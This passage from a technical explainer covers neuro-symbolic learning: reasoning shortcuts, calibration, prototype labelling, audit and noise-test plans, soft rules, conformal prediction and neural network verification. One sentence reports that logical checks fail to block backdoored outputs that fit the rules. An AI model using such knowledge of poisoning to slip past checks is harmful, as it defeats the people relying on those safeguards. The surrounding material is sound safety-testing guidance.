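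Van Krieken and colleagues dispute other researchers' claim that independence causes no trouble in practice. They say the test behind that claim used a rule without shortcuts, "the two digits are not both 1". The network learns what a 1 looks like from the label for two 1s, and can then work out the rest. On that task their own independent network read 99.9% of digits correctly. Independence can also do harm when a picture doesn't fully determine the concepts. If something blocks part of a self-driving car's view, for example, independent outputs may be unable to represent the true probabilities.

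A network that predicts whole combinations can represent this uncertainty, but it also needs a training objective that rewards spreading probability equally across the readings that fit. The table shows the expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, for the digits in the XOR task.

| Network and objective | Labels right (XOR) | Calibration error (XOR) | Digits right (task without shortcuts) |
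|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outputs, semantic loss | 99.8% | 55.0% | 99.9% |
| Whole combinations, semantic loss | 99.7% | 45.0% | 69.3% |
| Whole combinations, equal division | 99.7% | 6.6% | 75.7% |
| One digit after the other, equal division | 99.9% | 10.2% | 88.8% |

Both networks trained for equal division did much worse than the independent one on the task where the digits could be learned. A designer should therefore find out whether a task has shortcuts before choosing this objective.

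### Ensembles and averaging over symmetries

Designers can also measure doubt with several networks that each commit to one reading. BEARS, a method from 2024, trains an ensemble of networks to differ from one another and averages their predictions. The networks disagree on the concepts that the rules leave open. The method needs no concept labels, but the designer has to train and run several networks.

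The XOR experiment gives an idea of how many runs are enough. If each run independently has an 11 in 20 chance of taking the shortcut, two runs agree about half the time, while five all agree only about 7% of the time (0.55⁵ + 0.45⁵). Agreement still doesn't prove that the reading is right, because every run may take the same shortcut if it is much easier to learn than the correct reading.

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, get the same kind of uncertainty from one network by finding the renamings that leave every label unchanged and averaging the network's prediction over all of them. If the XOR network gives (0, 1) a probability of 0.98 and (1, 0) a probability of 0.02, averaging with the swapped version gives both 0.50, and the probability of "different" stays at 1. On digit tasks, they report better calibration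 than an ensemble trained for diversity. The averaging is exact only when the shortcuts are symmetries. Reading both 2 and 5 as 4 isn't a symmetry, because no renaming can separate the two digits again.

With either method, users still need outside information to determine which reading is right. An uncertain network can show an operator only that "red light" may mean "pedestrian".

### What a few labels can do

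The most direct source of outside information is a labelled picture of each concept. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses such pictures to build prototypes. The network turns every picture into a list of numbers, and a concept's prototype is the average of the lists for its labelled examples. A new picture gets a high probability for a concept if its list is close to that concept's prototype. In an ordinary network, a few labels have little influence when training on thousands of unlabelled pictures favours different answers. With prototypes, every training step depends on the distance to the average of the labelled examples.

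The main test used pairs of digits that were both even or both odd, labelled only with their sum. The table gives the F1 for reading the digits with DeepProbLog and with the semantic loss.

| Remedy | Labelled digits | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Redrawing the picture from the predicted concepts | none | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Entropy term in the loss | none | 0.01 | 0.01 |
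| Labels for two digits | every 4 and every 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| The same labels with the entropy term | every 4 and every 9 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Training on labelled digits first | 10, plus altered copies | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Prototypes | 10 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Ten well-chosen labels helped more than labelling every 4 and 9, which probably took thousands of labels, so covering all the concepts seems to matter more than the number of labels. On a task with coloured shapes, one labelled example per concept raised DeepProbLog's F1 from 0.25 to 0.94, but leaving one concept without an example lowered it to 0.65, and leaving out two lowered it to 0.42. Starting with ordinary training on the labelled shapes gave an F1 of 0.91, so on that task the labels contributed far more than the prototypes.

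The evidence from real driving scenes is weak. Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 images with 21 yes-or-no labels each. F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.16, with standard deviations of about 0.14, so the gain may be due to chance. The network merged fewer different concepts into one, but most of its concepts were still wrong.

Galván-López and colleagues keep the prototypes and simplify the training. Their method, Soft-PNet, stores combinations of concepts that the rules permit, scores those that fit the label by their closeness to the prototypes, and trains the network towards the best ones. Designers no longer have to write a separate loss for each task. With one labelled example per concept and ten runs per method, the results were:

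| Task | Method | Concepts right | Labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd digit pairs | no prototypes | 27.3% | 5.1% |
| | prototypes with semantic loss | 85.4% | 73.8% |
| | Soft-PNet | 96.4% | 93.0% |
| 4×4 Sudoku | no prototypes | 31.8% | 75.8% |
| | prototypes with semantic loss | 98.8% | 91.2% |
| | Soft-PNet | 98.6% | 89.8% |

The digit test used pairs of one even and one odd digit, which never occurred in training, so a network with a shortcut got the sums wrong as well. Prototypes with the semantic loss had an F1 of 0.98 in the 2025 paper but 0.83 in this table, with a standard deviation of 0.20, because some runs still learned shortcuts. One label per concept makes a shortcut much less likely but does not rule it out. Galván-López and colleagues did not test Soft-PNet on driving scenes.

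### How to look for shortcuts before trusting a check

An auditor can combine these methods, starting with the ones that need no labels.

1. Find out how the network learned each concept. If people labelled the concept directly, its ordinary error rate is the main concern, and the auditor can go to step 4. If training used only final labels, assume that a shortcut is possible.
2. List the combinations of concepts that occur in the training data, and have a solver search for other assignments that give the same labels. The program countrss estimates how many there are. An empty result is reassuring only if the search allowed two concepts to merge as well as change places.
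3. Note the concepts on which the assignments disagree. These are the ones to label, and every separate group of rules needs at least one.
4. Label a sample of pictures and tabulate the true concepts against the predicted ones. Choose pictures that separate the suspects, such as a pedestrian with no red light. A complete exchange shows up in the first few. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error when the network misreads 10% of such pictures, the auditor needs 29.
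5. Count how many of the possible concept values the network ever predicts. The reader that turned 2, 3, 4 and 5 into 4, 1, 5 and 4 uses three values for four digits, a collapse score of 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. A score of zero doesn't rule out an exchange.
6. If concept labels are unavailable, train the network several times from different random starts and compare the concepts. Disagreement between runs with equally good labels reveals a shortcut.
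7. Attach different rules to the same concepts and test cases with known answers: subtraction in place of addition, or the ambulance's rule in place of the car's. For the valve network, ask it how many hours the valve was open last week and compare the answer with the operator's log.

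## Testing the guarantee under noise and changed conditions

A network can learn the right meaning for every symbol and still misread some pictures. A check finds only the misreadings that make the network's readings break a rule, and many misreadings don't.

### Errors that break no rule

If the valve network reads an open valve as closed, V→G passes vacuously, even when the pipe is blocked. Errors also go unnoticed when the plant is working normally. This table lists every way of misreading one of the two instruments while V→G really holds:

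| Actual state | Instrument misread | Resulting readings | V→G |
|---|---|---|---|
| open, above zero | valve | closed, above zero | passes |
| open, above zero | gauge | open, zero | fails |
| closed, above zero | valve | open, above zero | passes |
| closed, above zero | gauge | closed, zero | passes |
| closed, zero | valve | open, zero | fails |
| closed, zero | gauge | closed, above zero | passes |

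The check catches two of the six errors. Three of the others pass vacuously, because the rule's "if" part is false. The remaining error, in the third row, passes even though the "if" part is true, because the needle is up for some other reason.

The same limit applies to larger sets of rules. Suppose a network makes 10,000 predictions, 500 of them are wrong, and 300 of the wrong ones satisfy every rule. Even a perfect solver can catch at most the other 200, or 40% of the errors. Discarding those 200 leaves 9,800 predictions with 300 errors, so the error rate falls from 5% to 3.1%. Lowering it further takes more rules, more sensors or a better network, rather than a faster solver or a verified proof checker.

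The 200 shrinks if two networks make mistakes together, because a conflict usually requires one of the readings to be right. Take 10,000 moments when the valve is open and the gauge reads above zero, and suppose each network is wrong in 500 of them. The check raises an alarm only when the gauge network is wrong and the valve network is right. If the errors are independent, it raises 475 alarms. If fog makes both networks wrong in the same 400 moments, it raises only 100, because in those 400 the readings are "closed" and "zero", which agree. Each network's error rate is the same in both cases, so testing the networks separately would not reveal the difference.

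A check on final answers can even favour the wrong system. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) gives an example from a test about family relations. One system extracted the right facts but got the wrong answer because its reasoning program was too limited. Another, trained with the program, invented the fact that Benjamin is Timothy's son and got the right answer. Logical checks have a similar limit when someone has tampered with the training data. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) found that the logic blocked wrong outputs that contradicted the rules but not those that fitted them.

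### A test plan

An engineer can measure these limits before relying on a check.

1. Record vacuous passes. For each rule, log how often the readings made its "if" part true.
2. Add noise such as blur, glare and fog, at several strengths. Apply it to one sensor at a time and then to all of them, to expose shared errors.
3. Delete each rule in turn, then add some false ones. Deletion shows which catches depend on a rule, and a false rule shows how many correct readings it would block.
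4. Change the source of the data, for example to another camera, plant or season, without retraining the network or adjusting the cut-offs.
5. For each condition, report three figures separately: catches (the share of wrong predictions that the check flags), false alarms (the share of correct predictions that it flags) and coverage (the share of inputs for which the system still gives an answer).

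The first step matters because vacuous passes inflate the pass rate. Suppose the valve network predicts "closed" in 9,000 of 10,000 moments, and the check raises 50 alarms. The pass rate is 99.5% overall, but only 95% in the 1,000 moments when the rule applied. If dirt on the lens then makes the network predict "closed" for every valve, the alarms stop and the pass rate rises to 100%.

The log should count all four combinations of readings, because V→G and the equivalent rule ¬G→¬V pass vacuously in different cases. A closed valve with a gauge at zero satisfies V→G vacuously but actually tests ¬G→¬V. A closed valve with a gauge above zero satisfies both vacuously.

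The last step keeps one figure from hiding another. These numbers are invented:

| Out of 10,000 predictions | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 500 | 2,000 |
| Catches | 200 (40%) | 500 (25%) |
| False alarms | 50 (0.5%) | 50 (0.6%) |
| Coverage | 9,750 (97.5%) | 9,450 (94.5%) |
| Wrong answers that get through | 300 | 1,500 |

In fog, five times as many wrong answers get past the check, even though the share of alarms that are justified rises from 80% to 91%. That share is misleading on its own, because it suggests that the check has improved. ARc's 99% soundness was misleading in a similar way, because its recall was low.

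### Noisy pictures and extra objects

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, ran the noise test on systems built with Scallop, a logic language that can train together with a network. They compared each system with a network of the same design that had learned the reasoning step from data. They then corrupted the test pictures with effects such as fog, rotation and motion blur, and measured the share of accuracy lost. The corrupted accuracies in this table follow from their figures:

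| Task | Network alone, clean → corrupted | With logic, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 2 digits | 98.4% → 61.2% | 98.6% → 78.9% |
| Sum of 5 digits | 28.3% → 11.8% | 96.3% → 50.2% |
| Counting 3s and 4s among 5 digits | 97.5% → 70.4% | 98.1% → 83.9% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 77.2% → 62.1% | 71.3% → 58.0% |
| Leaves | 86.3% → 60.2% | 81.8% → 57.5% |

Scallop uses only the k most likely ways of reaching each answer, and the table gives results for k = 3. With k = 5, the two-digit system lost 26% of its accuracy instead of 20%, and the leaf system, at 61.6%, came out slightly ahead of the network alone. Because the results change with k, small differences in the table mean little.

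The logical rules helped with the arithmetic tasks, where the rules are exact and every digit is visible, but not with CIFAR-10, where they relied on facts such as "has wheels" that a picture of a plane in flight may not show. Even in the arithmetic tasks, the rules could not be used to detect a misread digit, because the sum was computed from the digits as read and so always matched them.

Training can make the system more fragile if it leads to reasoning shortcuts, and Marconato and colleagues warn that badly grounded concepts may not carry over to new data. Richards and colleagues saw this in a task of deciding whether a line connects two dots. The Scallop systems had learned to signal the answer by switching a single dot on or off in a fixed place. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pictures removed 97% to 99% of these systems' accuracy, but 71% of the accuracy of the network alone.

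In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) changed the data instead of adding noise. They kept the rules the same but increased the number of objects in each picture from three to seven. They compared two systems. The first was a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, trained on three-object pictures to answer directly. The second used the same model, without that training, only to list the objects, and a logic circuit computed the answer exactly.

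| Task | Trained to answer directly, 3 → 7 objects | Reading plus exact logic, 3 → 7 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd? (XOR) | 99.8% → 52.0% | 97.4% → 60.3% |
| Sum of two numbers | 79.7% → 1.4% | 54.6% → 52.1% |
| Do all objects of one shape share a colour? | 100.0% → 57.8% | 96.0% → 92.2% |

The directly trained model had learned something that worked only for three objects. The circuit applied the right rule at every length, but its accuracy on XOR still ended only ten points above guessing, because the share of pictures the model read correctly fell from 97.1% with three digits to 48.8% with seven. About one picture in nine had a right answer based on wrong digits, since two misread digits cancel out in XOR.

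When the researchers improved the model's reading by training it to name the digits in three-digit pictures, its XOR accuracy on seven digits rose from 60.3% to 83.8%. This model had only seven billion parameters. Newer ones probably read such pictures much better, but the circuit can't correct for digits they still misread.

*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) changed text rather than pictures, swapping key nouns in logic problems. The swaps affected a language model with a solver less than the model alone, but the model alone was still more accurate.

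### False rules, hard and soft

A single false rule can cause unlimited error if the system treats it as certain. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) compares hard rules, which give forbidden combinations a probability of zero, with soft rules, which only make them less likely. A soft rule multiplies the probability of each combination that breaks it by e^(−βλ), where λ is the rule's weight and β sets the overall strength of all the rules. The system then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

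In the valve example, the networks gave a probability of 0.855 to an open valve with a gauge at zero. The hard rule V→G, which says that an open valve implies a gauge above zero, reduces that probability to zero. A soft rule with βλ = 2 multiplies it by 0.135, giving 0.116. After rescaling, this state has a probability of 44%, and an open valve with a gauge above zero has 36%. The soft rule therefore still ranks the gauge at zero as most probable, which is correct if the tank is empty but wrong if the gauge network misread the needle.

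Song and Hoehndorf prove that if errors in soft rules change the total penalty of each combination by at most ε, the logarithm of its probability under the rules changes by at most 2βε. Half of this limit comes from the change in penalty and half from rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 1 and ε = 1, a probability can change by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. Hard rules have no such limit. If one excludes a case that really occurs, training on examples of that case no longer corrects the network.

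Their experiments on driving scenes and digit tasks support these predictions. In these experiments, traffic rules written by experts become soft, but rules that are true by definition, such as "each picture shows exactly one digit", stay hard. By that standard, V→F should be soft, because it depends on the tank.

### Sets of answers with a stated coverage

A system can also express uncertainty by giving several answers. Conformal prediction produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, however badly calibrated the network is. It does this by measuring how wrong the network was on labelled examples outside its training data.

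Suppose a gauge can read zero, low or high, and the engineers want sets that are right 90% of the time.

1. They collect 99 labelled pictures, the calibration set.
2. For each picture, they compute a score, 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true reading. A high score means the network was surprised.
3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.85.
4. For a new picture, they keep every reading with a score of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 0.15. If the network gives zero 0.60, low 0.30 and high 0.10, the set is {zero, low}.

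With the new picture there are 100 scores, and its score is equally likely to have any rank among them. The new score is therefore among the 90 smallest with a probability of at least 90%, and whenever it is, the set contains the true reading. The probability that the set contains the true reading is also called coverage, but in the test plan coverage means the share of inputs that get an answer.

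Separate prediction sets for different outputs can contradict each other. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, remove the contradictions with a method called COCOCO. Suppose a system reads two digits and predicts their sum. Its set of digit pairs is {(3, 5), (8, 5)} and its set of sums is {8, 9}. COCOCO drops the sum 9, because neither pair adds up to it, and the pair (8, 5), because its sum, 13, isn't in the set of sums. This leaves {(3, 5)} and {8}. One pass is always enough to remove the contradictions, and no larger consistent pair of sets exists within the original two.

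If the rules are right and both sets contain the truth, this step never removes it. The sum set misses the truth with probability at most α and the pair set with probability at most β, so each revised set contains it with probability at least 1 − α − β. The two uncertainties add, as in Adams's bound. With α = β = 0.1, the guarantee falls from 90% to 80%.

Bortolotti and colleagues compared COCOCO with an earlier method that revises only the labels and so leaves contradictory concepts in place. Each entry below gives the average number of concept combinations in a set and how often the set contained the true combination.

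| Task | Labels revised only | COCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 5.3 combinations, 91% | 2.9 combinations, 83% |
| Restaurant reviews | 75.1 combinations, 90% | 53.5 combinations, 83% |
| Even or odd digit pairs | 100 combinations, 100% | 12.1 combinations, 90% |

The third task encourages reasoning shortcuts, and the network's single best pair of digits was right only 13% of the time. The earlier method listed all 100 possible pairs. COCOCO listed 12, which is more useful, though a user still can't tell which digits are in the picture. Users can also limit the size of the sets. When the X-ray sets were limited to two labels and five combinations, they contained the truth 91% and 89% of the time, respectively.

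Imperfect rules weaken the guarantee. In RIVAL-10, a set of object pictures, the attributes don't distinguish dogs from horses or cars from trucks, so even the true attributes give the right label only 80% of the time. The guarantee for labels becomes 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62. The measured figure was higher, at 0.89, but engineers can calculate the guarantee only if they know how often their rules fail.

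All these figures depend on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration examples and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. Most of the changes in the test plan violate this assumption, such as a new camera, a lens that slowly gets dirty, a week with an empty tank or an attacker who chooses the pictures. Other researchers have extended conformal prediction to some kinds of changed data, but COCOCO's guarantee doesn't include those extensions.

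Even with exchangeable data, the 90% is an average across conditions. Suppose 5% of pictures are foggy, both in the calibration set and in use. The sets could be right for 94% of the clear pictures and 14% of the foggy ones, because 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.90. If fog stayed for a week, the sets would be right 14% of the time that week. Engineers should therefore measure coverage separately for each condition they can identify.

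### Proving a property for every input in a region

Verification proves a property for every input in a stated region, so it makes no assumption about how often an input occurs. A typical region contains all images in which every pixel is within a small amount ε of its value in a given picture. *SoK* describes verification as the only technique in its survey that can establish whether any input in such a region changes a network's output.

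One method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − 3y + 1, where x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest x and highest y give the minimum, 1.9, and the highest x and lowest y give the maximum, 2.9. The logistic function turns these into 0.87 and 0.95. If this neuron gives the probability of V, that probability stays between 0.87 and 0.95 for every input in the region.

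Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, extend the method to whole neuro-symbolic systems. They compile the rules into a circuit, as SPL does, and attach it to the networks, so a standard verifier can treat the combined system as one large network.

The resulting bounds are sound but can be loose. If V lies between 0.87 and 0.95, G lies between 0.80 and 0.90, and the outputs are independent, the probability that V→G holds is (1 − V) + V × G. Its true minimum is 0.81, at V = 0.95 and G = 0.80. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of V as unrelated, so it uses 0.95 for the first and 0.87 for the second, which gives a lower bound of about 0.75. A lower bound above 0.5 proves that the rule remains more likely than not to hold, but one below 0.5 is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be above 0.5.

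Exact methods take far longer than the approximation. With n network outputs, an exact method may have to try all 2ⁿ combinations of their highest and lowest values. Marabou, an exact verifier, needed 314 seconds per picture to check a digit-reading network without any rules. Chiatti and colleagues note that verification guarantees often rest on simplified assumptions or heavy computation. In the digit tests, the approximation certified nearly as many cases as calculating the logical part exactly. For sums of five digits with ε = 0.001, the rates were 76.7% and 78.3%.

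Manginas and colleagues also tested their method on ROAD-R street scenes. One network detected red lights and stopped cars ahead, and another selected braking or accelerating. The rules required exactly one of the two actions, and required braking for either hazard.

| Largest change to a pixel (ε) | Frames certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
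| 0.001 | 0% |

Checking each frame took less than a tenth of a second, but the regions are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart. The largest change in the table is a quarter of that, so the certificates cover only changes too small for such a file to store, and don't extend to fog or glare. The 0% means that the bounds were too loose to rule out a dangerous neighbour for any frame, not that every frame has one.

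A certificate can also be vacuous. The braking rule holds whenever the first network detects no hazard, so a frame can pass because that network misses a red light in every image in the region. This should be uncommon, since the network was 97.2% accurate, but the certificate doesn't show whether the network missed a hazard or the road was empty.

### From the network to the whole program

Engineers usually want to prove something about a car or a plant rather than about a network's output. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) divides such a proof into three steps. In its example, a network controls the brakes of a car that follows another. If the car closes the gap at speed v and can brake at rate B, it needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop closing. A car closing at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres.

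1. The network has the required property. Whenever its inputs represent a gap longer than v²/(2B), its output represents braking by at least B. A neural network verifier can prove this.
2. Any network with this property brakes correctly in real units. The network works with numbers scaled to lie between −1 and 1, so this step covers the conversion to and from metres and seconds.
3. Any controller that brakes correctly in this way prevents a collision. This follows from the equations of motion.

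The proof chains the steps with modus ponens, like the valve proof. If the engineers retrain the network, they only have to repeat the first step. The conclusion still depends on the sensors, because the proof is about the measured gap, and a faulty sensor could measure 30 metres when the real gap is 20.

The verifier may also be wrong. Komendantskaya notes that even exact verifiers have bugs and rounding errors that can invalidate their proofs. As with ordinary solvers, the remedy is to have the verifier write out its proof for a smaller program to check. The first such checker for Marabou was ordinary C++ code that could also make rounding errors. Other researchers then wrote a version that uses exact arithmetic and proved it correct.

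### When the specification contains a network

The braking property is easy to write down because its inputs are a speed and a distance. "Slow down when there is a stop sign" is much harder, since someone would have to define in pixels every position, angle and shape a stop sign can have. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a way around this. They use a second network g, a specification network, to recognise the sign. With f as the network that drives the car, the property becomes:

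if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

The verifier turns both networks into formulas, with one equation for each neuron, and looks for an image that breaks the property. If no such image exists, the property holds for every input.

Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 verification tasks on small networks for digits and traffic signs. One property was that f agrees with g whenever g recognises a certain class. The verifier proved this for all the traffic-sign networks. For the digit networks, it found counterexamples in all cases but one, where it ran out of time. The researchers think the low resolution of the traffic-sign images, 16 by 16 pixels, explains the difference. But the proof would also succeed if g never answered "yes", so a tester should first confirm that g recognises real signs.

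When the region contains every possible image, counterexamples can be useless because most look like random noise. Xie and colleagues therefore added another network, trained to reproduce ordinary pictures, and considered only images it could reproduce well. The counterexamples then looked like digits, which made them more helpful for finding faults.

The stop-sign proof applies only to images in which g detects a sign. If g misses one sign in a hundred, the property is vacuously true for those images, and f may accelerate through the junction without violating the property. If stickers on a sign make both networks miss it, the car doesn't stop even though the proof is valid. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, preferably with a different design, and suggest that regulators could supply specification networks. This makes shared errors less likely, but only tests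 on labelled pictures can show how many remain. Proving that g recognises every stop sign would require defining a stop sign in pixels, which g was meant to avoid.
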